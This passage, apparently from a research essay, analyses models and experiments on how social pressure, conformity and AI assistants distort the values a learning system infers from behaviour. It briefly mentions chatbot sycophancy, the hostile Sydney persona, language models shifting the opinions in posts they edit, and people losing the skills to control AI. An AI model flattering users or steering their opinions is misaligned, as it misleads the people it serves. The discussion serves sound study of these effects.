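If the learner knows that h and J are the same in both villages, it can find them by solving 1.367 = h + 0.878J and −1.201 = h − 0.834J. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2.568 = 1.712J, so J = 1.5 and h = 0.05. Manski similarly notes that multiple equilibria can make social effects easier to identify, because they create differences between groups that people's circumstances don't explain.

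The assumption that the villages are alike is hard to justify. If one village attracted people who love quiet Fridays and the other people who love fishing, preferences of 1.37 and −1.20 with no social pressure would produce exactly the same logs. Randomly assigning people to groups of different composition would rule this out, but a developer can rarely do that outside an experiment.

Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, use data on smoking in schools to estimate extensions of Brock and Durlauf's model. They find social influence both within schools and among friends, and their estimates are consistent with similar schools settling at different levels of smoking. These results depend on the model describing students and their friendships roughly correctly.

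Richer data on relationships can also help. Cohen-Cole (2004) shows that the linear version of the reflection problem disappears if people care about several reference groups and the model includes influence both within and between groups. A deckhand who looks to both his own village and his wife's provides information that one who looks to a single village can't. The learner must still know which groups matter to each person.

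### Watching what happens when pressure changes

Suppose an outside buyer weakens the villagers' habit of watching one another, and J falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The share staying ashore falls from 94% to 55% in one village and rises from 8% to 55% in the other. If private preferences stayed the same, the learner can infer from these large shifts that pressure had produced most of the earlier difference. To calculate h, the learner would still need to know how far the pressure had fallen.

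Behaviour can change suddenly even when social pressure hasn't eased. If J stays at 1.5 and a strike briefly raises the second village above 45%, it will go on to 94%, far past the 52.5% that people would choose in private. A learner that took the new figure as the village's opinion without pressure would be wrong by almost as much as before, in the opposite direction. Kuran describes something similar in the Iranian Revolution. Many of the Shah's supporters joined Khomeini's camp as Khomeini's victory began to seem more likely, so their new public position was no more reliable a guide to their private views than the old one.

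Watching a community as it changes can still help if the learner knows how long influence takes to act. If people respond to last year's average, for example, the order of events helps to separate influence from shared preferences. But Manski points out that researchers have assumed delays ranging from none to a generation, usually without evidence. The event that reduced the pressure may also have given people new reasons to change their minds, in which case h would no longer be constant.

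### Putting a social term in the learner's model

A developer can also fit h and J together, using the formula for P(yes) above instead of the usual assumption that people choose what they want. The other repairs supply the data for this, and the learner can then account for its uncertainty about J when it estimates h.

Small errors in J matter a lot when pressure is strong. Overestimating J by 4% is enough to change the sign of h in the village where 94% stay ashore, and underestimating it by 4% is enough in the other village. A single best estimate would hide this, so a learner would do better to report the range of preferences that fit, and to ask people before acting wherever that range includes both signs.

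The formula also assumes that everyone feels the same pressure and responds to the average of the whole village. Neither is true in Centola and colleagues' simulation, where people respond to eight neighbours and differ in their convictions. Adding a single J to the model would improve on J = 0, but it wouldn't recover the views of the 995 opponents.

### If people value conforming

These repairs treat J as something to subtract, but many people like doing what their neighbours do. A Friday ashore may be pleasant because the whole harbour is quiet, so a household that stays ashore alone has a different and perhaps worse day. Brock and Durlauf describe the social term as a desire to conform, which makes it part of what people want.

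*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further, arguing that the vast majority of behaviour has social causes and modelling individual preferences as mostly constructed from social influences. If that is right, subtracting every social influence would leave rather little instead of uncovering a truer self, and h would describe a person who has never existed.

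This reply is a strong objection to a learner that deletes J, but it doesn't justify one that ignores J. Suppose that conforming has real value for the villagers. Then 1.37 and −1.20, which were bad estimates of private preference, correctly describe how much a typical household gains or loses by staying ashore, given what the others do, and a system advising one household should use them. But a system helping the whole second village reconsider its custom would need h and J separately. For a household with no special reasons of its own, matching the others is worth 1.20 when they fish and would be worth 1.37 if they all adopted the first village's custom. The estimate of −1.20 would lead the system to advise against a change that would benefit most people.

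The social term also combines motives that deserve different treatment. One household may enjoy company, another may need its neighbours' boats nearby for safety, and a third may fear a broken window, yet all three could have J = 1.5 and behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies here, because behaviour can't show whether conformity belongs in the reward function, as something people want, or in the planner, as something that stops them from getting what they want.

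A developer could ask people in private whether they would prefer a village where nobody minded what they did on Fridays. Those who enjoy the shared quiet might say no, and those who fear resentment would probably say yes. Their answers would be better grounds for keeping or removing J than a general rule that social influence is either noise or value.

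## Models in which the AI system changes the values it learns

In the models so far, the learner observes people without affecting them. But an assistant that a household consults every day can change what the household thinks about Fridays, and it then learns from the household it has changed. The independence condition fails, but the result depends on how this feedback loop works, and could range from a short delay to a shared belief that new evidence can't shift.

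### An assistant that learns from its user

Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. A person's values, V, are positions on one or more numerical scales, and M is the assistant's estimate of V. E is the set of values that would serve the person best under current conditions, so it changes as conditions change. In the fishing village, V could be the share of Fridays a household thinks it should stay ashore, M the assistant's estimate of that share, and E the share that would suit the household best given the current fish stock.

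At each step, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values:

M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

The user's values change as well:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + w[E(t) − V(t)] + s[V̄(t) − V(t)] + α[M(t) − V(t)] + noise

The user learns from experience at rate w and moves towards the neighbours' average V̄ at rate s and towards the assistant's estimate at rate α. The noise stands for people trying things out.

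Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", which could mislead, because in the equations α measures only how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards M. They acknowledge in a footnote that α could equally be seen as a type of AI influence. They reason that people trust an assistant that fits them closely, and that this trust gives it influence. But an assistant could have a lot of influence or little, however well it fits its user. The results are therefore about influence, and don't show that following a user's values faithfully does harm.

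### How far the user falls behind

Suppose the fish stock declines steadily, so that E moves a distance v at every step. Neighbours can be left out, because when everyone faces the same E, social influence doesn't change the population's average. After a while V and M also move at speed v, each a constant distance behind E. For the assistant this requires λ(V − M) = v, so

V − M = v/λ

The user moves forward through experience and backward through the assistant's pull, which requires w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v. Substituting for V − M and rearranging gives

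E − V = (α + λ)v / (λw)

With λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user's lag is 20 times the drift per step if α = 0, 40 times if α = 0.1 and 120 times if α = 0.5. A lag of 20 times the drift per step occurs even without AI influence, because the user takes time to learn from experience. The rest arises because the assistant keeps pulling the user back towards their earlier values.

The gap between user and assistant, v/λ, doesn't depend on α, so it is ten times the drift in all three cases. An accuracy test that compares the assistant's estimate with the user's current values can't detect this failure of independence, because it would show the same small error whether the user was 20 or 120 steps of drift behind.

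Users may not notice either, because in the model they judge the assistant by how well it agrees with them. They use it with probability exp(−γ(V − M)²), which is 99.8% at every level of α with the default γ = 5 and a drift of 0.002 per step. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap because user and assistant can agree closely while both are far from E. Sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, would hide even the small remaining gap.

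The lag grows further if people also learn about the world through the assistant. If a user perceives conditions as an equal mix of E and M, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 40 to 90.

### Shocks, local variety and institutions

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden jump in E. With α = 0.1, users fell far behind and then recovered quickly. With α = 0.5, they were still far from E when the simulation ended, 120 steps after the jump, and were still using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe these users as trapped, but the model's equations imply that they recover slowly. Ignoring noise, users close 90% of the gap in about 45 steps without AI influence, 97 steps with α = 0.1 and 286 steps with α = 0.5. An appendix includes a proof that every displacement eventually dies away. This is therefore only a weak form of lock-in, though a society that suffered a new shock every hundred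 steps might never catch up.

Assistants do not contribute to the paper's main result on the loss of local variety. Suppose two groups live in unchanging conditions that favour opposite values, +1 and −1. Each assistant's estimate, M, eventually equals its user's value, V, so the AI term becomes zero. Only experience and neighbours then influence the users' values, and if both act at a rate of 0.05, the groups settle at +0.33 and −0.33.

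AI systems do reduce variety if the model is extended so that every assistant's estimate also moves toward a fixed set of values written by the developer. If those values are at 0 and the estimates move toward them at a rate of 0.1, then with α = λ = 0.1 the two groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never interact.

In another extension, laws, schools and employers adjust to what people value, so E depends partly on V. If institutions move towards the population's average at rate κ while outside forces push E along at speed v₀, the speed of change settles at

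v = v₀ / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

With κ = 0.05, conditions change at 50% of v₀ without AI influence, 33% with α = 0.1 and 14% with α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this slowdown double stagnation. It would be easy to overlook because institutions slow down along with people, so the user's lag rises only from 10 to 17 times v₀.

### Adapting the rates

The paper's remedy is to let the rates vary. One rule lowers α when the user is far from E and restores it afterwards. On its own, this rule leaves the assistant's estimate near the old values, and the estimate pulls the user back once α recovers. A second rule raises λ at the same time, so that the estimate catches up with the user before α recovers.

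Both rules take the distance between V and E as input. Measuring this distance requires knowing which values suit the user, so an assistant that could do it would have little left to learn from the user's behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need proxy signals instead.

Keeping λ high all the time requires no knowledge of E. The lag depends on AI influence only through the ratio α/λ, so at α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the lag from 120 to 30. According to the paper, such rapid adjustment might cause oscillations.

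A different model, from Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), gives a reason to update slowly. It adds an AI system to DeGroot's averaging model. Everyone receives one piece of evidence at the start and none later. The AI averages people's current beliefs, mixes the result with its own previous output, and feeds it back to them. People belong to a majority or a minority group and listen mostly to their own group, so the majority's views are already over-represented.

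If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting the two groups' data improve the consensus across the whole range of segregation and reliance on AI that Acemoglu and colleagues consider. If it updates too fast, practically none do, because it feeds the majority's beliefs back to the population before the minority's evidence has had much effect.

The two models give different results because their assumptions about new information differ. In the first, people keep getting new information about E from experience, and an assistant that updates quickly interferes less with it. In the second, people get no new information, so the task is to preserve the evidence they started with. A developer choosing an update speed would need to know whether users are still learning from their own experience or mainly repeating one another. Acemoglu and colleagues find that separate systems, each trained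 on the people with first-hand knowledge of a topic, improve learning at any update speed.

### If there is nothing to track

AI influence harms people in the model of Tomašev and colleagues because of the assumption that people do better by following a moving E. If E stands still (v = 0), users end up at E whatever the value of α.

The formula for the lag assumes steady drift, but in the simulations E takes each step in a random direction, so many steps cancel out. The same equations then give a typical lag of 3.2 step lengths without AI influence, 4.3 with α = 0.1 and 7.5 with α = 0.5. An α of 0.5 therefore multiplies the lag by 2.3, compared with 6 under steady drift.

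Values might also drift without direction, as customs do under random copying. Without E and the neighbours in the equations, only noise and the assistant act on the user. The user's values still wander, but in the long run each random change shifts them only λ/(α + λ) as far as it would without the assistant. With λ = 0.1, that is half as far when α = 0.1 and a sixth as far when α = 0.5. There is no lag, because the user's values are no longer tracking anything. The assistant that held people back in the first version now makes their values more stable, which might suit a developer who wants a stable target but not a user who wants to stay open to change.

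Even if E exists, people may be wrong to follow it. Under a dictatorship, the values that serve a person best could include keeping quiet. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an assistant that holds to past values could protect people when the change is harmful. In all these variations of the model, an assistant that learns from the past and influences the present slows changes in values, good or bad. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers regulate this influence, so that people's values develop in ways those people would endorse on reflection.

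### When people and an AI count the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop that can preserve an error permanently, unlike a lag after a shock, which eventually disappears.

Suppose a hundred skippers and one AI system are estimating the size of the fish stock, so N = 101. Every day each skipper takes a new reading, which contains random error, and averages it with their own earlier readings to get a private estimate. Each skipper also has a combined belief, based on their private estimate and what the AI reported. The AI receives only the combined beliefs, pools them and reports the result to everyone.

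Beliefs carry more weight when they are more precise. Precision is one divided by the variance, so twice as many independent readings give twice the precision. The AI multiplies each skipper's stated precision by λ₁, and each skipper multiplies the AI's by λ₂. (Neither is related to the update rate λ above.)

As in DeGroot's model, nobody corrects for repetition. The AI's report already contains a skipper's own readings, and the AI then collects the inflated belief. Consider a single reading with a weight of 1. The AI gives it a weight of λ₁ and reports to a hundred skippers, who each give it λ₁λ₂. Together they now give it 100λ₁λ₂. In general, each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

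(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if this product is at most 1, and do so with probability zero if it exceeds 1. With N = 101, the product exceeds 1 when both discounts are above 0.1. If both are 0.09, each trip multiplies old evidence by 0.81, so the repeated evidence fades. If both are 0.12, each trip multiplies it by 1.44, or by about 38 over ten trips. New readings arrive at a constant rate, so the exponentially growing old evidence outweighs them. The random errors of the first days stay in the combined belief while everyone's confidence rises without limit.

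The paper states the theorem for private estimates, but the proof concerns combined beliefs. A skipper's private average still converges on the truth, so every skipper has the evidence that would correct the mistake but gives it almost no weight.

The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the error, which can be small. With both discounts at 0.12 and only the skippers taking readings, the final error in the equations is about 3% of the typical error in one reading. Correctly pooling the first eleven days of readings would be about as accurate. The loss of responsiveness is more serious, because the combined belief would hardly move if the stock collapsed a year later.

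The threshold looks very easy to cross with a million users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people discount a source more heavily as the group behind it grows. If the AI averages its users' precisions instead of adding them, λ₁ becomes 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so beliefs lock in only if people treat the AI's report as more reliable than their own combined belief.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, find a comparable threshold for errors that pass between a population and an AI that retrains on what people believe. Let a be the factor by which the network amplifies an error in each round, μ the share of people's information that comes from AI, and δ the share of errors that people catch or forget. Without any filtering of the AI's output, their equations imply that errors die out only if

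(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)a + μ] < 1

With a = 1.2 and μ = 0.3, errors grow if people catch 10% of them and fade if they catch 15%. Catching more of them would therefore prevent the growth, whereas slower retraining would only delay it, because the condition for growth doesn't depend on the speed of retraining.

### From beliefs to values

A belief about the size of a fish stock can be false because the size is a fact. Many values have no such fact behind them, but the same double counting applies to them. Suppose a developer's earlier chatbots have shaped the standards of the people who rate its new one. If the developer treats their ratings as fresh evidence, it becomes more confident in preferences that its own products helped to create. Those preferences need not be bad, but people's later experience of living by them will count for less and less, which is a problem for anyone who thinks values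 should be open to correction by experience.

Values also differ from facts in that each person may have a different right answer. Replace the fish stock with the share of Fridays that each household would like to spend ashore, as judged from its own experience, and suppose households treat the AI's summary as evidence about what they want. Below the threshold, the same equations imply that each household settles on a mixture of its own figure and the village average, with its own figure weighted by

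1 − (N − 1)λ₁λ₂

With both discounts at 0.09, a household's own experience has a weight of 19%. A household whose experience favours spending every Friday ashore, in a village where the average is 30% of Fridays, ends up wanting 43%. This loop is harmless when people are estimating a fact, because everyone's evidence points to the same number, but when they are forming values it removes most of the difference between them before the theorem predicts lock-in. Qiu and colleagues use loss of diversity as an early sign of lock-in in their simulations and their study of chat logs, but for values that loss may be the main harm.

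One remedy is to track where each report came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained language models to do this and tested them in a simulated feedback loop. Each of three rounds added one AI-derived report and up to three human repetitions of it, but no new evidence. Training reduced three measures of drift and error by averages of 65% to 77% in one model family and 79% to 91% in another.

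The simulation recorded the source of every report, but people rarely know which of their opinions came from a chatbot. A developer might instead compare users with people whom AI hasn't influenced. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether such people still exist.

### An AI that edits what people tell each other

AI systems can also affect people who never ask them for advice. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft and improve social media posts from human-written texts, with instructions to preserve their meaning. They scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On most topics the models shifted texts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The opinions models gave when asked directly only moderately predicted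 the direction of these shifts. For example, the models made favourable statements about atheism, but their edits moved posts against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then add such an editor to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Each person gives a weight k to their innate opinion and the rest to neighbours' posts, which the AI has edited. An opinion x comes out as

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

so each edit pulls it towards ν, the one position that the AI leaves unchanged. If x̄₀ is the average innate opinion, a single round of editing shifts the average by B = (1 − m)(ν − x̄₀). If everyone has the same k and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by

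B(1 − k) / [k + (1 − k)(1 − m)]

Suppose opinion starts at 0.40 and the AI pulls posts towards 1, with m = 0.9 and k = 0.3. One round of editing shifts the average by 0.06. The final shift is larger because neighbours respond to the edited posts by writing more favourable ones, which the AI then edits again. It reaches 0.11, which takes opinion to 0.51, past the midpoint. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who is connected to everyone in the network and never changes opinion. In their simulations on real social networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the shift from one round of editing.

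A system that learned from the posts would be even further off. In the example, people's innate opinions average 0.40, their current opinions 0.51, and the posts that appear online 0.56. Edits by the learner or a similar system cause the whole difference.

Unlike most social influence, this kind leaves a record. A platform that keeps both the drafts and the edited posts can measure f directly and recover current opinions, and if it also knows k, it can recover innate opinions. In the model, opinion would return to 0.40 if the editing stopped. This assumes that innate opinions stay fixed, which is doubtful for people who grow up reading edited posts.

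Whoever runs the system can partly choose ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on the platform X that uses the language model Grok to explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. The explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts. When the researchers removed a guideline telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant. If a learner later found more pro-life opinion on the platform, it would partly be measuring the effect of the company's guideline.

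### Culture that needs fewer human carriers

In all these models, people still hold the values and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues see a limit on how much harm culture can do to people, because it needs human hosts. That limit would loosen as AI systems took over more of the work of passing culture on. The limit came from selection on whole communities and also on individuals, since a custom needed some appeal to the people who took it up. Neither kind of selection requires anyone to plan for human welfare, so the protection could weaken without anyone noticing.

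Kulveit and colleagues give no equations, but the payoff-biased copying rule can illustrate the argument. Let p be the share of circulating advice that recommends some custom. People who try the custom tend to stop recommending it, with B = −0.05, while AI systems tend to repeat it, with B = 0.1, perhaps because it is common in their training data. If AI systems do a share a of the transmitting, then overall

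B = −0.05(1 − a) + 0.1a

This is positive when *a* exceeds one third, so the advice spreads towards 100% even though people who follow it tend to reject it. A rise in popularity is then no longer evidence that people tend to adopt the custom, and a learner trained on the advice would wrongly conclude that they value it.

A small real-world example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an early case of a cultural strain that spreads because machines reproduce it easily, and note that it did little harm.

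They also expect AI to speed up cultural change. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam and online radicalisation, and faster change would leave less time to build such defences. This concern is almost the opposite of the worry that assistants will hold people's values in place. Both could happen at once if AI systems generate new ideas quickly while personal assistants tie each user to old ones, and the models can't be used to predict which effect would be larger.

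One objection is that "human interests" are not a fixed standard, since culture shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues concede this, but reply that we can still compare how different cultural patterns affect people's welfare. That comparison works for customs that leave people hungry or afraid, but it helps less when people enjoy a culture because AI systems have shaped their tastes.

Competition between groups might also offer some protection. In the simulations of *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), it can favour ways of using AI that keep human culture developing, if the boundaries between groups are strong. Those boundaries would probably weaken if most of the world used the same few assistants. In the natural selection model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), by contrast, selection favours people who rely on AI when failures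 caused by that dependence are rare, and these people may keep too few skills of their own to control the AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, which in the illustration means that *a* keeps rising. Progress alone wouldn't be enough, because people could use very capable systems and still judge advice by how well it works for them. This protection would weaken much faster if they also left that judgment to their assistants.

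## Laboratory experiments on influence, conventions and repeated histories

Laboratory experimenters can control who sees whose choices, pay people to prefer one option, and run the same situation several times with different people. They can then compare a group's behaviour with preferences they set or measured themselves. An observer of a real village sees only one history and has to guess what its people privately want.

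### Following the majority of one's neighbours

DeGroot's averaging model assumes that people treat every opinion they hear as fresh evidence. A Bayesian learner would instead infer from those opinions what their neighbours knew. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) looked for both kinds of learner among 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City.

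Seven players at a time sat apart, each with a sheet showing who was linked to whom. The experimenters randomly picked one of two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with five blue and two yellow. Each player got a private clue with a 5/7 chance of matching the bag's main colour and guessed which bag it was. Players then saw the guesses of those they were linked to and guessed again, for about six rounds. A correct guess earned the villagers most of a day's wage.

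Players saw their neighbours' guesses but not their degrees of belief, so averaging here means siding with the majority of one's neighbours, which is also the strongest form of conformist transmission. A group that does this can get stuck on one guess. Suppose three deckhands all talk to one another and each has one friend elsewhere. If all three guess blue in the same round, each hears two blue guesses and at most one yellow from then on, so none ever changes. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a group like this, in which every member has more links inside the group than outside it, a clan.

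Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked at the cases where a clan had agreed on the wrong bag and Bayesian learners would have changed their minds. The clans of Indian villagers kept the wrong guess in 94.6% of these cases and the clans of Mexican students in 30.3%, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Using the full record of guesses, the researchers estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. These estimates have standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

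This experiment supports a majority-vote version of DeGroot's model, strongly in one population and partly in the other, though Ye and Zino cite it more broadly as a validation of the model. It also supports conformist copying, because the players followed the majority even though the experimenters paid them for being right, not for agreeing. The effect could be large outside the laboratory. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated majority-following on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with first clues that were right 60% of the time, an average of 20% to 25% of people ended up stuck on the wrong answer.

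### Hearing the same source twice

*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) tested whether people allow for shared sources behind other people's guesses. In groups of 40, 1,040 online workers guessed one after another which of two possibilities was correct. Each person saw some of the earlier guesses and had a private clue that, on its own, would give the right answer 69% of the time. The chance of seeing any given earlier guess was 25% in sparse networks and 75% in dense ones.

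In the dense networks, fully rational players would allow for shared sources and be right at least 96.8% of the time by the 33rd person. People who ignore shared sources should do worse there, because the first few guesses reach them by many routes and they count the same guesses each time.

The last eight people in each group were right about 78% of the time in sparse networks and 73% in dense ones, so seeing fewer people's guesses doubled the benefit of seeing any. In a second version of the experiment, the first 32 people saw nobody else's guesses, so their answers were independent. The last eight were then right 68.2% of the time when they saw few of those answers and 72.5% when they saw many, which suggests that long lists of guesses did not simply confuse people.

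Both experiments need a correct answer to score people against, so they show double counting only for matters of fact. People are probably no more careful with moral opinions that keep coming back to them, since no result ever exposes the mistake.

### How groups settle on a name

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had people play the naming game online in groups of 24, 48 and 96. In every round, paired players each typed a name for the same pictured face. A match earned each of them 50 cents and a mismatch cost each of them 25. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices and did not know how many others were playing.

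When any two players could meet, one name had spread to over 60% of the group by round 12 and to everyone by about round 22. The group of 96 took about as long as the groups of 24. When each player met only the same four people, different names became common in different parts of the network, and none displaced the others. After 25 rounds, about a third of the players on average used the most common name.

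This need not contradict Ellison's result that local interaction speeds up the choice of a convention. Ellison's conventions differ in their payoffs, so the better reply can spread from a small group, whereas no name in this game pays more than another. Local variety may therefore mean that people have found the options equally good, or only that people in different groups seldom meet.

In the mixed groups, an observer who saw only the end of the game would find complete agreement, though the players agreed only because they wanted to match. In every game, the players proposed more names than there were players, so no early favourite explains the outcome. The trivial subject helps the test isolate the wish to match, but it also limits the result, because players had no reason to resist when calling a face by one name rather than another left nobody worse off.

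These groups had no newcomers, whereas models of cultural transmission mostly concern what newcomers adopt. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) studied pairs of people who had to match colours on a screen. Pairs developed arbitrary rankings of the colours and used them to decide which to pick. When the researchers paired an experienced player with a beginner, the new pair reached a convention faster, but it was not the one the experienced player had used before. Experience seems to have taught people how to settle on a ranking more than which ranking to use.

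This result fits poorly with models in which a learner copies a teacher's variant. It fits better with the view that people reconstruct what they learn, as in the earlier experiments where chains of learners drifted towards their shared biases about mathematical functions. But a pair is a special case because the beginner makes up half of the population, whereas a newcomer to a village of a hundred households faces 99 that already agree.

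### Overturning a name that everyone uses

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used the same game to test how large a committed minority must be to change an established convention. They recruited 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30, waited until each group had settled on a name, and then added confederates who always used a different name. The stakes were small, at 10 cents a round (*Tipping Point Supplementary Materials*, 2018).

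The groups came in five pairs, each with a minority below 25% in one group and a minority of 25% to 31% in the other. All five smaller minorities failed; the largest was 21%. On average, only 6% of the ordinary players in those groups were using the new name at the end. All five larger minorities won over most of their group, and those of 25% to 27% won over 72% to 100% of the ordinary players. In one pair, the failed and successful minorities differed by a single person.

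Centola and colleagues tested a model like Wyse and Foxall's, in which players choose names based on the ones they remember. When players were assumed to remember 9 to 13 encounters, the model correctly predicted 80% of individual choices. The experimenters paid people to match, so following the majority was the best way to earn money. The result therefore doesn't show that people conform when they gain nothing by it. The players also couldn't have copied whoever was most successful, because they never saw what anyone else had earned.

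Centola and colleagues say that the 25% figure is not universal. The sharpness of the change is probably the more general finding, and it is a problem for the stability condition. In the group where the minority failed at 21%, nearly everyone else still used the old name, so a developer with those data would have had no reason to expect that a slightly larger minority could get most of the group to switch.

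### Norms that outlast the preferences behind them

A name is valuable only because people share it, but *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) gave participants a reason to prefer one option over another. The experiment divided 1,020 people into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In every round, each person was matched with a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, people began to earn more from green, until nearly everyone did. Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for the one who had chosen the less popular colour.

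In the threshold model that the experiment tests, a person who now prefers green switches once the share of others choosing green reaches

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ) b/p

Here b is the extra income from the preferred colour, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is how many rounds sooner the person expects the change to come if they switch now. If they expect no effect, γ is 0 and f is the society's tipping threshold. That threshold is 43% when b is 14% of p.

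Somebody has to go first, which requires an f of zero or less. If γ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, one of the cases Andreoni and colleagues consider, the formula implies that 56% of the people who prefer green would go first in a society with a tipping threshold of 23%, 31% would at a threshold of 30%, and almost nobody would at 43%. The model therefore predicts that societies change if their threshold is below about 35% and stay with blue if it is higher.

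It was right in 96% of the societies. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the same economists describe what happened in the main conditions:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Players choose the penalty | Set by the players | 1 of 6 |
| Higher benefit or lower penalty | 30% or 23% | 11 of 12 |
| Public information or a poll | 43% | 10 of 12 |

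In the baseline societies, the share choosing green never rose above 20%, although by the end nearly everyone would have preferred a green norm. The accuracy condition fails here, and the private preferences are known because the experimenters set them. A learner that treated choices as preferences would conclude that at least 80% of these people wanted blue. The participants knew how preferences would shift over time, so the blue norm persisted without the mistaken beliefs that pluralistic ignorance requires.

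When players could choose the penalty themselves, they kept it too high for the norm to change. At first, those who still preferred blue set high penalties. Later, many who preferred green did too, to avoid the losses from a messy transition. In the simulation of *The Emperor's Dilemma*, opponents of a norm enforce it to seem sincere. In this experiment, real people also enforced a norm they didn't prefer, but for a more practical reason. Penalties are therefore weak evidence that the people who impose them like the norm.

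The last row of the table complicates the advice to ask people in private. Letting people state their preferred colour in a poll, or telling them what members of such societies currently preferred, usually ended the norm even though the payoffs stayed the same. A developer who surveyed a community and published the answers might therefore change the behaviour the system was about to learn from. Most people would welcome the change in this case, but the independence condition would still fail.

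Faster news about what others were doing had no such benefit and could hold change back. This makes sense if the news was mostly that everyone was still choosing blue.

### When a choice stands for a side

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested whether a norm still tips when people see it as part of who they are. Around the 2020 US presidential election, they recruited about 800 people who felt warmly towards one candidate and coldly towards the other. They placed these people in groups of 12, made up of either all Democrats or all Republicans. Within each group, members were paired at random and earned more if both chose the same one of two options.

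Once a group had a norm, the experimenters began paying a random half of its members to abandon it. Those players could earn 350 points by switching, while the rest could earn only 200 or 50. In some groups the two options were the symbols @ and #. In the others they were pictures of a triumphant Joe Biden and a triumphant Donald Trump, which had no effect on anyone's pay.

With the neutral symbols, the change spread far beyond the people paid to make it. Ehret and colleagues measured an average spillover of 69% of the maximum, so if half of a group were paid to choose the new option, about 85% would choose it. With the pictures, they found no spillover. Before the payments began, every Democratic group had quickly settled on Biden and every Republican group on Trump. Afterward, some players switched, others refused, and partners kept failing to match until the session ended.

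The groups with pictures had agreed faster and more completely than those with symbols, but by the time the payments began, both kinds had a clear majority behind one option. An observer could not have told from those majorities alone how much the options meant to the players. Their response to the payments showed that the pictures meant a good deal to them and the symbols very little. The strongest evidence comes from paid players who stuck with their own candidate, because switching would have earned them more whatever their partners did. Unpaid players who stayed put may just have expected their partners to do the same. To find out whether a custom is a value or only a convention, it therefore helps to see what people do when departing from it has become safe and profitable.

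Centola and colleagues had expected attachment to an old norm to matter less. When they gave simulated players a bias towards the established name, the minority needed to overturn it grew only slightly. The behaviour of real partisans suggests that this bias can be far stronger than the simulation assumed. Many moral convictions are tied to a religion, a party or a nation, so tipping points from naming games are a poor guide to when such convictions will change. However, the participants in Ehret and colleagues' experiment were committed partisans during an election, and people with weaker loyalties might well have taken the money.

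### Eight histories of the same music market

Path dependence is difficult to study outside the laboratory because each society has only one history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories of the same market. They set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

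All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and a random selection of visitors. A song's share of the downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently, so downloads did not simply reflect taste. Popular songs were also more dominant in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs by popularity instead of in a random grid, although part of the increase may have come from people starting at the top of a list.

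Taste still affected how well songs did. The songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues conclude that markets "do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences". A learner with the chart from one world could safely infer that the top song was not among the worst, but not whether listeners really preferred the fifth song to the twentieth.

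### Partisan positions that could have been reversed

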